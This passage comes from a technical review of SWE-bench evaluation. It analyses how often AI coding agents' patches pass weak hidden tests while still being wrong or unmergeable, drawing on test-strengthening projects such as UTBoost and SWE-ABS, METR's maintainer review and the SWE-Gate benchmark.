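The effect on the solve rates is smaller because a solve rate is a share of all tasks, not of passing patches. Three agents attempted 500 tasks each, and 97 wrong patches out of 1,500 attempts is 6.5 percentage points. The paper's text gives 6.4, which is the rounded 11.0% multiplied by the average solve rate of 58.5%. The abstract gives 6.2, which does not follow from the counts in the paper. Wang and colleagues had the same mismatch in their first version, so it may be left over from an earlier draft.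 The gap is too small to affect any conclusion.

How the estimate treats the sample and the undecided cases matters more:

| Assumption | Wrong patches | Share of passing patches | Inflation of the solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only patches that failed a developer test or that the authors judged wrong | 79 | 9.0% | 5.3 points |
| Wang and colleagues' method | 97 | 11.1% | 6.5 points |
| Scale up only the patches that passed all developer tests | 104 | 11.8% | 6.9 points |
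| Count every undecided patch as wrong | 269 | 30.7% | 18.0 points |

The top row adds, without extrapolation, the 68 patches that failed a developer test and the 11 in the sample that passed all of those tests but were still wrong. The third row corrects for a small imbalance, since patches that failed a developer test made up 17% of the suspicious group but only 14% of the sample. It counts all 68 as wrong and applies the error rate among the other sampled patches, 11 of 66, to the rest of the suspicious group. This correction raises the total slightly.

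The 11% estimate in effect counts all 51 undecided patches as correct, while the bottom row counts them all as wrong. Neither is plausible, and the study provides no evidence of where the true rate falls between them. Sampling error is minor by comparison. Wang and colleagues put the margin for a sample of 77 at 9.4 percentage points either way, which would move the 11% to between 8% and 14%. A larger sample would narrow that range but would also contain more undecided patches.

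Wu and colleagues do not repeat the estimate of inflation for this sort of reason. They report the raw counts and note that extending the sample to all 877 patches depends on the study's sampling assumptions. Their caution about the 6 points is sensible. The 11% is better read as a cautious figure for demonstrably wrong patches, since it also leaves out any wrong patch that passed the developers' tests and that PatchDiff did not flag.

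The undecided cases also affect comparisons between agents. LearnByInteract led OpenHands by 7.2 points on the published scores. Running all developer tests cuts the lead to 6.4 points. Removing every suspicious patch cuts it to 2.2, because LearnByInteract had 97 of them and OpenHands had 72. Removing them all understates both agents' scores, since some suspicious patches are correct, but a lead of a few points could easily come from one agent having more suspicious patches that passed the tests.

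### Newer agents

The three agents solved between 53% and 62% of SWE-bench Verified. The top score was 76.8% by September 2025, according to Martinez and Franch, and 80.9% in February 2026, according to OpenAI. The 11% may not hold for agents at that level. A better model should make fewer careless mistakes, such as catching an error that doesn't exist. But the tasks it newly passes are ones that earlier agents failed, and fixes for these tasks may be the most likely to be only partly right.

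Agents still write incorrect patches that pass the tests. *Probe to Generate* (2026) describes a Django patch by another agent, Trae. The task was to change `escape()`, which converts characters with a special meaning in web pages into codes. The function `urlize()`, which turns web addresses in a text into links, relies on the format of those codes. The developers updated both functions, but Trae updated only `escape()`, so `urlize()` still expects the old format. The patch passed because the tests check only the output of `escape()`. Yu and colleagues found that strengthened tests rejected 2,184 of 11,041 passing patches from the top 30 agents.

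Published scores rarely account for patches that pass the tests but are incorrect. Martinez and Franch found that papers by software engineering researchers typically separate correct patches from those that merely pass, while papers written for an AI audience report only how many pass.

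## Adding stronger tests to SWE-bench Verified

Wang and colleagues identified wrong patches by past agents, but new agents are still graded with the same weak tests. Two projects tried to strengthen the tests so that SWE-bench Verified would reject wrong patches from any agent. The first was *UTBoost* (Yu, Zhu and colleagues, June 2025). Boxi Yu then led a larger team that released SWE-ABS in March 2026 and presented it at ICML, a machine-learning conference. On the same 11,041 passing patches, UTBoost's tests reject about 1% and SWE-ABS's about 20%. Either UTBoost's tests miss most of the wrong patches, or SWE-ABS's reject many correct ones, or both.

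### Finding a place for a new test

EvalPlus could strengthen HumanEval just by inventing inputs, because every task there is a single function. In a real project, a test has to go into a suitable file, import the right modules and set up whatever the code needs. UTBoost has GPT-4o find a place for each new test in three steps:

1. GPT-4o reads the issue, the developers' tests and a list of the project's files, and picks the three files most likely to need new tests.
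2. UTBoost reduces those files to the headers of their classes and functions, and GPT-4o picks the relevant ones.
3. GPT-4o reads the code it picked in full and chooses the lines where new tests should go.

UTBoost then gives GPT-4o those lines, plus ten more on either side, and prompts it to write tests and the imports they need. It collects 61 answers per task, 60 of them with the model's randomness increased for variety, for about $1.60. UTBoost never gives GPT-4o the gold patch.

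UTBoost uses the gold patch only as the standard for judging results. It requires the new tests to give the same results on the program with an agent's patch as on the program with the gold patch. Two of the paper's authors reviewed each difference and agreed on whether the original tests were too weak. The method needs a passing patch to compare with the gold patch, so it covers only tasks that some agent had passed, which made up 81.6% of SWE-bench Verified at the time.

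One of the weak tests they found is in seaborn-3010, a task from a plotting library. The library's `PolyFit` class, which fits a curve through a set of points, could not handle missing data. The developers' test has missing values in both x and y. An IBM agent's patch removes missing values from x and y separately and raises an error if the resulting lists differ in length. UTBoost's new test has missing values only in x, which triggers that error.

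Judging by the lines that Yu and colleagues print, the agent's patch also has a worse fault. It removes missing values from x and y separately, which can pair values from different points. If the x values are 1, 2, missing, 4, 5 and the y values are 1, 4, 9, missing, 25, each list keeps four values, so the patch raises no error. But it pairs x = 4 with y = 9 and fits a curve through a point that was never in the data. The seaborn developers' fix instead drops every point that lacks either value.

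In seaborn's release notes, *v0.12.1 (October 2022)*, the developers describe the fix as making `PolyFit` robust to missing data. A function that stops with an error when one x value is missing is not robust, so this verdict does not depend on the gold patch.

### Failures that the grading software overlooked

Yu and colleagues also found errors in the software that reads the test logs. SWE-bench has a parser for each project, about 23 lines of code on average, that extracts the name and result of each test. When a Django test has a description, Django prints the test's name on one line and the description on the next, followed by the result. The parser took the text before the result as the name, so in the task django-13710 it recorded a test called "Regression for #9362" instead of `test_immutable_content_type`. In another Django task it misread 55 tests.

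Yu and colleagues wrote a parser that searches earlier lines of the log for each test's real name, and used it to correct the lists of fail-to-pass and pass-to-pass tests for 271 of the 500 tasks. Most of the wrong names had probably done no harm, since the old parser misread the log of an agent's patch in the same way. But 79 patches that had counted as solutions failed under the new parser and the corrected lists.

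The table gives the counts for SWE-bench Verified and for SWE-bench Lite, a 300-task selection from the original benchmark:

| | Lite | Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks whose tests the authors judged too weak | 23 | 26 |
| Passing patches on those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Patches that the new tests reject | 170 | 92 |
| Patches that fail once the parser is repaired | 64 | 79 |
| Rejected patches in all, each counted once | 176 | 169 |

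The developers' tests apparently caught the 79 patches in the parser row, but the grading software misread the results, so these patches are not evidence of weak tests. The new tests account for 92 of the 169 rejections on SWE-bench Verified, including two patches that are also in the parser row. The paper's headline figure of 345 wrong patches combines both causes and both benchmarks, which share some tasks.

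The corrections changed the scores very little. On the December 2024 leaderboard, Amazon's agent led with 55.0%, followed by devlo with 54.2%. After the corrections, seven fewer of Amazon's patches and three fewer of devlo's counted as correct, which left both agents at 53.6%. Eleven of the 45 agents changed rank.

### How SWE-ABS writes its first tests

SWE-ABS uses a newer model, GPT-5, and shows it the gold patch from the start. Its first stage has four steps:

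1. **Writing tests.** GPT-5 works in a copy of the project that already contains the gold patch, where it can run commands. It reads the issue, the gold patch and the developers' tests. Then it writes a new test file that covers as many unusual cases as it can think of, and revises the file until the gold patch passes.
2. **Removing details of the gold patch.** GPT-5 reviews its own tests for exact error messages, for an order of results that the issue doesn't demand, and for similar dependence on the gold patch. It then loosens them. In a task from the astronomy library astropy, one test had required an error message word for word. The loosened test looks only for a few key words and the names of the columns involved.
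3. **Finding the relevant lines.** SWE-ABS uses program slicing, which traces how values move through code. From the lines the gold patch changed, it follows variables forward to the lines that use them (F) and backward to the lines that set them (B). It stays inside the function or class that the patch changed. The relevant lines are R = (F ∪ B) ∩ E, where E is the set of lines that a computer can execute, which leaves out comments and blank lines.
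4. **Reaching the lines that the tests miss.** SWE-ABS runs the tests and records the set X of lines that they execute. Coverage is |X ∩ R| / |R|. If there are ten relevant lines and the tests run eight of them, coverage is 80%, and GPT-5 has to add tests that reach the other two.

### Patches that are wrong on purpose

As Liu and colleagues saw on HumanEval, a test can run a faulty line and still pass. The second stage of SWE-ABS therefore uses mutation testing, a technique from the 1970s in which a tester plants a fault in a program and checks whether any tests fail. Traditional tools plant faults mechanically, such as by changing a plus sign to a minus. SWE-ABS instead asks GPT-5 for up to two faulty versions of each gold patch, called mutants. A mutant must relate to the issue, behave differently from the gold patch and still pass the tests it is given.

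Another astropy task, astropy-14365, involves reading data files that mark missing values with the word `NO`, in any mix of upper and lower case. The gold patch converts each word to upper case before comparing it with `NO`. A mutant checks only for `NO` and `no`, so it misses `No`. The developers' tests use only `NO` and `no`.

GPT-5's code doesn't always match its description. In a matplotlib task, it described breaking the handling of grid lines but had only deleted a comment. Language models therefore cast three votes on whether each mutant concerns the issue and three on whether it is equivalent to the gold patch, meaning it behaves the same way. SWE-ABS discards the irrelevant mutants. In a sample of 100 mutants, the votes on equivalence matched the authors' hand labels 98% of the time.

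SWE-ABS then runs the first-stage tests on the remaining mutants. If a non-equivalent mutant passes, GPT-5 writes a new test that the gold patch passes and the mutant fails. If an equivalent mutant fails, GPT-5 loosens the tests that rejected it. The final set consists of the first-stage tests, with the loosened versions replacing the originals, plus the new tests.

### What the new tests did to the scores

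For the main experiment, Yu and colleagues collected every passing patch from the top 30 agents on the SWE-bench Verified leaderboard at the end of 2025 and ran the tests from both projects on them. A task counts as strengthened if the added tests reject at least one patch that had passed.

| Added tests | Tasks strengthened (of 500) | Patches rejected (of 11,041) | Average fall in solve rate | Rank correlation |
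|---|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 10 | 105 (1.0%) | 0.7 points | 0.98 |
| SWE-ABS | 251 | 2,184 (19.8%) | 14.6 points | 0.82 |

The agent TRAE, with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from first place to fifth as its score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%. Live-SWE-agent, running Gemini 3 Pro, took first place with 65.4%. The agent Bloop rose eleven places and an older version of TRAE fell eleven, the largest changes in rank.

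The rank correlation is Spearman's ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where d is the number of places an agent moved and n is the number of agents. It is 1 if the order stays the same and 0 if the two orders are unrelated. Applying the formula to the published positions gives 0.83, close to the 0.82 in the main results. The 0.79 in the paper's appendix is therefore probably left over from an earlier draft.

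All 30 agents changed position, but only 8.4 points separated the first from the thirtieth, and several were tied. When scores are this close, even a small correction will change most of the ranks. UTBoost's tests lowered the average score by less than a point and still changed 24 positions.

The ranking changes much less when the models' scores are further apart. Yu and colleagues also tested 29 models that all ran in the same simple agent, with original scores between 8.0% and 74.4%. No model moved more than three places. The strengthened tests rejected between 21% and 35% of each model's passing patches. The rate was below 24% for each of the four best models, so better models may produce slightly fewer false passes, but the strongest models of 2025 still produced them.

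Most of the gains came from the simplest part of the method, in which GPT-5 wrote tests with access to the gold patch and the ability to run them. The tests it wrote before SWE-ABS measured coverage or created any mutants strengthened 190 tasks, three quarters of the final total, and lowered the average score by 10.3 points. Slicing and coverage added only eight tasks, bringing the totals to 198 tasks and 11.3 points, and the mutants raised them to 251 tasks and 14.6 points. (The paper's text gives the number of tasks added by the mutants as 44, but its table and the conference slides by Yu and colleagues give 53.)

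Yu and colleagues also applied SWE-ABS to 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, a harder benchmark with tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. It strengthened the tests for 97 of them (64.7%), and scores fell by an average of 16.5 points. The share of tasks with strengthened tests varied by language, from 49 of 65 in Python to 2 of 11 in TypeScript.

The SWE-ABS paper reasonably concludes that a benchmark can be hard for agents and still have weak tests, but the two strengthening rates are not directly comparable. Some agent had passed each of the 150 SWE-bench Pro tasks, while the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified include some that no leading agent passed. SWE-ABS cannot strengthen a task without a passing patch to reject, so this difference would tend to make the SWE-bench Pro rate higher. However, the SWE-bench Pro patches came from 13 agents instead of 30, which left fewer chances to find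 a wrong one.

### Does the issue require what the new tests check?

Some of the rejected patches are plainly wrong. Sphinx, a documentation tool, has a function that turns parsed Python code back into text. It should write `A[1, 2]` without parentheses around the numbers, but one agent removed the parentheses from every tuple used as an index, so `A[()]` became `A[]`, which isn't valid Python. A SymPy task asked for a fix to a bug that turned objects of a user's own subclass of `Permutation` back into plain `Permutation` objects. Bloop fixed only part of the code that creates them.

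In other cases a test may reject a patch only because it differs from the gold patch. SWE-ABS has two safeguards against this. In the first stage GPT-5 loosens its own tests, and in the second the equivalent mutants expose tests that are too strict.

But equivalent mutants behave just like the gold patch, so they can expose a test that depends on how the code is written, but not one that requires behaviour the issue doesn't specify. If GPT-5 wrote a correct patch that behaved differently from the gold patch, SWE-ABS would probably treat it as a wrong mutant and add a test to reject it. The voting instructions prevent one version of this mistake by telling the models to treat a changed parameter as irrelevant unless the issue specifies its original value.

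Yu and colleagues knew of this risk and inspected the new tests for all 500 tasks by hand. They found tests in 53 tasks that enforced details of the gold patch, and revised or removed these tests before calculating the main results.

In pytest-7205, one of the 53, the testing tool pytest crashed under a strict Python setting when it displayed a parameter made of raw bytes. The developers fixed this by passing the parameter through a function that shortens long values, with a limit of 42 characters. The issue doesn't require any limit, and the function's default is 240, but one of the SWE-ABS tests checked that the output was at most 42 characters. GPT-5 missed this when it reviewed its own tests.

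Yu and colleagues describe the 53 tasks as a false-negative rate of 10.6%. Wu and colleagues point out that this is a percentage of tasks, not the percentage of correct patches that the tests reject. The figure also applies to the tests before they were corrected.

The paper gives a second set of results that leaves the new tests for those 53 tasks out entirely. The average fall is then 11.2 points instead of 14.6, and the rank correlation is 0.86. Subtracting these results from the main ones shows what the 53 tasks contribute after the corrections:

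| | The 53 corrected tasks | The other 447 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks strengthened | 45 (85%) | 206 (46%) |
| Patches rejected | 501 | 1,683 |
| Patches rejected per task | 9.5 | 3.8 |
| Share of the average fall | 3.3 points | 11.2 points |

Even with corrected tests, the 53 tasks have two and a half times as many rejected patches per task as the others. The inspection may have missed some over-specific tests. Or these tasks may have vaguer issue descriptions, which would cause agents to make more real mistakes and GPT-5 to rely more on the gold patch. The results fit either explanation, so 11.2 points is the safer figure.

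It may still be too high, because at least one doubtful test seems to have survived the inspection. Yu and colleagues open their paper with django-10973, the Django task about passing on a database password. Their added test uses a number as the password, so the 25 patches that don't convert it to text, as the gold patch does with `str(passwd)`, fail.

In the original three-sentence request, *Use subprocess.run and PGPASSWORD for client in postgres backend*, Bowring proposed that Django start PostgreSQL's command-line program with a newer Python function and pass the password in the `PGPASSWORD` environment variable. He argued that this would make the code simpler and more reliable. He did not mention passwords that are not text.

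Numeric passwords did not work before the change either. The older Django code called `replace` on the password to escape special characters before writing it to a temporary file. Python numbers have no `replace` method, so a numeric password would have caused an error. The same code converted the port number to text but not the password, which suggests that the developers expected ports to be numbers and passwords to be text. The gold patch, Django's *Fixed #30173 -- Simplified db.backends.postgresql.client*, added the conversion for passwords, but all the passwords in its tests are text.

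A patch without the conversion therefore does what was requested and breaks nothing that used to work, so it is correct in the literal sense. A maintainer might still ask for the conversion, since it is a small change and "more reliable" could be stretched to include it. But SWE-ABS counts all 25 patches as wrong. Since the comparison includes only 30 agents, most of the leading agents appear to have left out the conversion. They more likely did so because the request didn't call for it than because they all overlooked the same problem.

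The paper's error analysis cannot show how common such cases are. Two of the authors sorted 100 rejected patches by type of error and put 47 under faulty logic and 35 under incomplete fixes. Most of the others had the wrong data type or mishandled a boundary case. The conference slides by Yu and colleagues give somewhat different numbers, with 46 and 29 patches in the two largest groups. The slides also report a Cohen's kappa of 0.67, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance, so the two authors agreed fairly well about the type of error. But they assumed that every rejected patch was wrong, and neither version has a category for correct patches.

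### Why SWE-ABS rejected twenty times as many patches

The gap between the projects is partly due to the choice of patches. UTBoost originally found 26 tasks with weak tests, but only ten count as strengthened when its tests run on patches from the top agents of 2025. UTBoost identifies a weak test by finding a submitted patch that behaves differently from the gold patch, so its tests target mistakes that agents made in 2024, which newer agents may no longer make. The SWE-ABS paper claims a 25-fold improvement by comparing its 251 tasks with these ten. Compared with UTBoost's original 26, the improvement is about tenfold.

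Most of the remaining difference probably comes from the model and from the information and tools it had. GPT-4o wrote its tests from the issue and the developers' tests, and UTBoost ran them only afterwards. GPT-5 had the gold patch and could run and revise its tests. The mutants can't be the main reason, since GPT-5's first tests strengthened 190 tasks without them. The method doesn't depend on GPT-5 in particular. On a sample of 50 tasks, SWE-ABS strengthened 31 with GPT-5 and 31 with GLM-4.7, an open model, although the average fall was smaller with GLM-4.7 (15.9 points against 19.4). Separating the effect of a better model from that of showing it the gold patch would require running UTBoost with a newer model.

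When a model writes tests, the gold patch shows it which special cases the developers thought of, and those are good places to look for omissions. But developers also add things that nobody asked for, such as a 42-character limit, and the model can easily mistake them for requirements.

The two projects also differed in what people reviewed. For UTBoost, two authors reviewed the patches and the tests whenever the results differed, before concluding that the original tests were at fault. For SWE-ABS, the authors inspected the new tests and then counted every patch that failed them as wrong. Wang and colleagues could not tell whether the patch was wrong for most of the differences they inspected with PatchDiff, and SWE-ABS probably rejects many such patches.

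### Outside evidence on the rejected patches

There seems to be no published study in which people outside the SWE-ABS project judged the patches it rejected. Wu and colleagues examined the SWE-ABS paper for their audit but did not re-judge any patches. They report the 2,184 rejections as a count that depends on how the revised tests define correct behaviour.

*SWEPatchTest* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) provides some indirect evidence, since it studied how well models write tests in general. The researchers had coding agents write tests for 619 tasks from SWE-bench Pro and two other benchmarks. They ran these tests on patches by many different agents, including 27,749 patches that had passed the official tests and 54,830 that had failed them.

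| Model that wrote the tests | Wrong patches rejected | Correct patches accepted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 88.6% | 50.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 85.9% | 66.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 74.1% | 76.5% |

GPT-5.6-sol's tests caught more wrong patches than any other model's, but they also rejected about half of the correct ones. They classified every patch correctly on only 9.2% of the tasks, and no other model's tests did better.

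These rates don't apply directly to SWE-ABS. Lu and colleagues used the official tests to decide which patches were correct, so some of the "correct" patches that a model's tests rejected may have been false passes. They also removed the tasks that were easiest for test writers. On about 40% of the tasks, GPT-5.6-sol's tests didn't meet the basic requirement of failing on the original code and passing with the gold patch. SWE-ABS makes sure that the gold patch passes its tests, which excludes the most obviously broken ones.

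However, a test that the gold patch passes can still reject many correct patches. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, the task was to make the `default_bind` setting in the web server Caddy accept several network addresses. GPT-5.6-sol's test failed on the original code and passed with the gold patch, as it should. But it also checked for an error when the setting was empty, which neither the issue nor the official tests require. On this task, the model's tests rejected about half of the patches that had passed the official tests and accepted a third of those that had failed.

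A fair check of SWE-ABS would have people who know the projects review a sample of the 2,184 rejected patches, with the option of judging a patch correct.

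## Asking maintainers whether they would merge patches that pass

Wang and colleagues could not tell whether 51 of their 77 sampled patches were correct, because the issues were too vague. A project's maintainers can often settle such questions, since they decide how the project should behave. In March 2026 METR had four maintainers review 296 patches that AI agents had written for SWE-bench Verified, and estimated that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass the hidden tests. That is far above the 11% that Wang and colleagues estimated to be wrong. Much of the difference probably comes from the stricter standard, since a maintainer can also reject a patch that works.

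### A first review of 18 tasks

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller trial that used 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' developers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue. An agent running Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted the issues without seeing the developers' tests, and its patches passed those tests 38% of the time. METR's own researchers then reviewed 15 patches and judged that none was ready to merge.

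Four of the 15 patches had passed the tests, but one still got the core functionality wrong. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three broke formatting or typing rules, and two had other quality problems. METR estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to make a passing patch mergeable, about a third of the average time the developers had taken per task.

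Three of the four patches did what the task required and still needed work. Four patches are too few to estimate how often this happens, and the reviewers were not maintainers.

### How the maintainers worked

For the 2026 study, METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx and one of pytest. Their projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The patches came from Epoch AI's existing runs of five models, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests. The other 31 match the number of failing patches METR used in a separate check.

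METR uploaded the patches to private copies of the repositories, restored to their state at the time of each issue, so that maintainers could review them on GitHub as usual. For each patch, a maintainer either accepted it or requested changes, gave the main reason for any refusal, and rated its progress towards being mergeable from 0 to 100%. Maintainers saw the same issue several times with different patches, but they did not become harsher or more lenient in later rounds.

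The review differed from the maintainers' ordinary work in two ways. The old versions of the projects could not run continuous integration, the automatic checks a project normally runs on every pull request, so METR told the maintainers that the patches had passed tests. METR also asked them to overlook missing tests, because nobody had told the agents to write proper ones. This favoured the agents, since all four passing patches in the 2025 review lacked proper tests.

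The maintainers knew that people had written some of the patches, but not which ones. Knowing could have biased their decisions. In a survey in *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), 146 reviewers were less willing to accept an AI's refactoring (a rewrite that should leave behaviour unchanged) than a person's, and only 21 were more willing, although both had passed the automatic checks. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) compared pull requests within the same repositories and found that projects merged agents' work 10.4 percentage points less often than people's if it was openly labelled, and 4.0 points less often if it was not. The labelled and unlabelled work may differ in other ways, so prejudice may not explain the whole difference. METR concedes that its maintainers could sometimes have guessed whether a person wrote a patch, from the style of the code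 or because they recognised a fix their project had already merged.

### Rejecting fixes that the projects had already merged

To measure the noise in the maintainers' verdicts, METR mixed in the gold patches for 47 randomly chosen tasks. The projects had merged all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 32 of them (68%). On average, they rated the gold patches as about 90% of the way to mergeable, so many of the refusals were probably over minor problems.

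METR therefore expresses each model's merge rate as a percentage of the rate for gold patches. If the maintainers would merge a model's patches on 34% of the tasks, its adjusted score is 34 / 68 = 50%. Hidden-test scores need no adjustment because every gold patch passes those tests.

After this adjustment, the average merge rate is 24.2 points below the average solve rate, with a standard error of 2.7. Without it, the gap is 34.9 points. These two gaps are enough to work out the averages themselves. Let T be the percentage of tasks on which a model's patch passes the tests, and M the percentage on which maintainers would merge it:

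- T − M = 34.9
- T − M / 0.68 = 24.2

Subtracting the second line from the first gives M × (1 / 0.68 − 1) = 10.7, so M is about 22.7 and T about 57.6. The maintainers thus accepted about 39% of the agents' patches that passed the tests, compared with 68% of the gold patches. The agents' rate is about 42% lower, which is the "roughly half" in METR's summary.

The adjustment adds uncertainty, because the 68% comes from only 47 gold patches and has a margin of about 13 points either way. METR left this margin out of its error bars. A true rate of 55% would shrink the adjusted gap to about 16 points, and one of 81% would widen it to about 30. If maintainers accepted some gold patches because they recognised them, the 68% is too high and the adjusted gap is too large. The gap is clearly real, but the study can't support a figure as precise as 24.2 points.

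### Faulty code and unwelcome code

If a maintainer rightly rejects a passing patch because its core functionality is faulty or it breaks other code, the patch is a false pass. A patch rejected for poor code quality, which includes departures from the project's conventions, may still work correctly.

The mix of reasons changed from model to model:

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | What METR observed |
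|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Starting point for the comparison |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more mergeable patches than 3.5, but also more passing patches with faults in core functionality |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more mergeable patches than 3.7, but many more whose only fault was code quality |
| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mostly better code quality than Opus 4 |

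Counting every refusal as a wrong patch would therefore especially understate how often GPT-5's patches were correct. GPT-5 passed the tests on nearly as many tasks as Claude Sonnet 4.5, and objections to style accounted for much of its poorer result with the maintainers.

The Decoder's news report on the study, *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, quotes METR as attributing "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals to basic functional errors rather than style. Maintainers know how their project should behave, so they can recognise errors that no test covers. But they read the code without running the project's checks, and could have misread it. Their reasons for refusing the 15 gold patches would be a useful control, showing how often maintainers report a bug in code that the project had accepted. METR gives the overall rate for gold patches but breaks down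 the reasons only for the models' patches.

The progress ratings separate serious shortfalls from small ones. About 85% of gold patches were rated 80% or higher. In METR's unadjusted figures, the share of tasks on which agents' patches reached that rating was 23.8 percentage points lower than the share on which they passed the tests, so about 59% of passing patches reached it. The other 41% or so needed more than finishing touches, compared with about 15% of gold patches. Not all of those passing patches are false passes, because the ratings combine behaviour and quality.

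### Is the gap growing?

Solve rates rose faster than merge rates over the period, by 9.6 points a year after adjustment. METR calls this only weak evidence, and its own checks show why. The figures below are adjusted in the same way, and a negative trend means that merge rates rose faster:

| Data included | Average gap (points) | Yearly growth of the gap (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| All models and projects | 24.2 | 9.6 (5.5) |
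| Only models that led the field at release | 20.6 | 4.1 (12.1) |
| scikit-learn | 18.3 | −12.1 (10.0) |
| Sphinx | 23.3 | 21.4 (7.6) |
| pytest | 43.1 | 23.7 (10.5) |

The second row drops only GPT-5, which removes most of the trend. The gap appears in every row. Its size varies a lot between projects, but Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so pytest's 43-point gap could reflect one strict reviewer as easily as anything about the project.

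METR also converted the scores into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people need, at which it succeeds half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon is about 50 minutes by the hidden tests and 8 minutes by the maintainers' verdicts. GPT-5's horizon falls from 39 minutes to 2. These estimates are rough because most tasks in the benchmark are similar in length, and METR draws no conclusion from them about the speed of progress.

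The Entropic Thoughts blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* compared three kinds of line by using each to predict every model's merge rate from those of the other four. A flat line had the lowest mean squared error, at 0.0100, compared with 0.0117 for a line with a single step up in late 2024 and 0.0129 for a rising line. The author concluded that language models had not become better at programming for more than a year.

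Five data points are too few to support that conclusion. The square roots of those errors are 11.4, 10.8 and 10.0 percentage points, so the flat line's error is less than 1.5 points lower than either alternative's. The method also puts a sloping line at a disadvantage, because the line has to be extrapolated whenever the first or last model is left out. The blog's newsletter, *LLMs are not getting better, SQL in Haskell, and maths!* (2026), acknowledges a habit of describing any slight positive trend as no trend. The data do show that merge rates did not clearly rise during 2025, while solve rates did.

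Newer models might do better, but METR's *Notes*, its list of shorter research updates, had no repeat of the study as of mid-November 2026. The nearest substitute is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, the maker of the coding agent Devin. Maintainers set tasks in their own projects and wrote the grading criteria (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Some criteria are "blockers", which a patch must meet to be merged, and a patch that fails any of them scores zero. On the harder version in Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the best model, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 45.5%. So models far newer than those METR tested still often miss what maintainers ask for, but the tasks are also much harder, so the scores can't be used to extend METR's trend.

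### One attempt, and an assumption about false fails

METR does not claim that the agents can't produce mergeable work. Each model had a single attempt in one standard agent setup, whereas human contributors usually revise a pull request after comments. Better instructions might fix many of the quality problems. The study measures how much a solve rate overstates the share of issues an agent can finish unaided, and it doesn't compare agents with people on equal terms. According to The Decoder, study co-author Joel Becker argued that AI capabilities double every three to six months, which would soon close even a tenfold gap.

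A less obvious weakness is that METR assumed maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the hidden tests. To check this, it had maintainers review 31 failing patches for 27 issues, and on one issue (3.7%) the tests had rejected a valid fix. The patches were not a random sample, and with only 27 issues the true rate could be as high as 19%. If maintainers would merge 19% of the failing patches, the adjusted gap would fall from 24 points to about 12. A rate that high is plausible, given OpenAI's warning that tests from pull requests can be overly strict.

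### Turning review comments into tests

Maintainers' time is scarce, so a benchmark that needs it for every new model will seldom be run. *SWE-Gate* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tries to reuse requests that reviewers have already made. In one pull request for the data-validation library Pydantic, for example, the contributor's code worked as intended, but a reviewer pointed out that it changed a public interface and would break other people's programs. A test can check for this kind of break as easily as it can check the new feature.

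The benchmark has 303 tasks in 75 Python projects. He and colleagues built them in five steps:

1. They collected merged pull requests from established projects, and a language model extracted the changes that reviewers had explicitly requested. Filters removed requests about formatting, naming, documentation and tests, along with anything too vague to check.
2. A language model kept a request only if a patch could plausibly fix the reported problem and still ignore the request. Such a request became a "review constraint".
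3. An agent carried the constraint over to a different project with suitable code. There it planted a bug and wrote a functional test, which passes on the original code and fails on the buggy version.
4. The agent wrote a second test for the constraint, and two repairs. Both repairs pass the functional test, but only one of them passes the constraint test.
5. After running every combination, they had a language model screen the tasks for common defects and then inspected the remaining ones by hand.

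Moving the constraint to another project makes it harder for a model to succeed by remembering the original fix, but it also makes the bugs artificial.

In one task, the function that exports a pandas table to the statistics program Stata silently accepts data types that Stata cannot store. According to the issue, the function should raise an explicit error. The constraint is that the error message must also name the offending type. A patch that raises an error with a generic message passes the functional test but fails the constraint test.

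This resembles the scikit-learn task in which the hidden test demanded a warning in exact words that the agent could not have known. The difference is that in SWE-Gate's main experiment the agent reads the constraint along with the issue. He and colleagues also ran each model without it:

| Model | Repairs that passed the functional tests | Of these, broke the constraint | Share | Share when the agent was not told the constraint |
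|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 227 | 67 | 29.5% | 45.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 202 | 72 | 35.6% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 187 | 67 | 35.8% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 28 | 15 | 53.6% | 79.2% |
| All four | 644 | 221 | 34.3% | 49.0% |

The last column is weak evidence about correctness, because an agent isn't at fault for missing a requirement it never saw. The 221 failures are stronger evidence, because in each one the agent had the requirement in its instructions and submitted a repair that the constraint test rejected.

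The failures suggest that agents often fix the reported case and stop. Among functionally successful repairs, the three stronger models met only 46% to 63% of the constraints that required a fix to cover more than the immediate failure. They did about as badly on constraints about releasing resources such as open files, which also require attention to code beyond the point of failure. They met 74% to 82% of the constraints about telling a missing value from an empty one, which a small local change can often satisfy. The constraints may also have distracted the agents from the bug, since all four models passed fewer functional tests when given them, with drops of 0.7 to 9.9 points. However, each model had only one run per task in each condition.

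The 34% is not an estimate for ordinary pull requests, because He and colleagues kept only tasks in which a natural repair violates the constraint. They also validated each constraint test on just one repair that should pass and one that should fail. SWE-bench's own tests have the same weakness, and some of the 221 repairs may have met the constraint in a way the test did not allow. The inspection was meant to catch tests that required more than the description, but a similar inspection of SWE-ABS missed at least one doubtful test.

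### What a refusal or a merge can prove

These studies count quite different things as failures:

| | Who or what decides | What counts as a failure | Does a failure mean wrong behaviour? |
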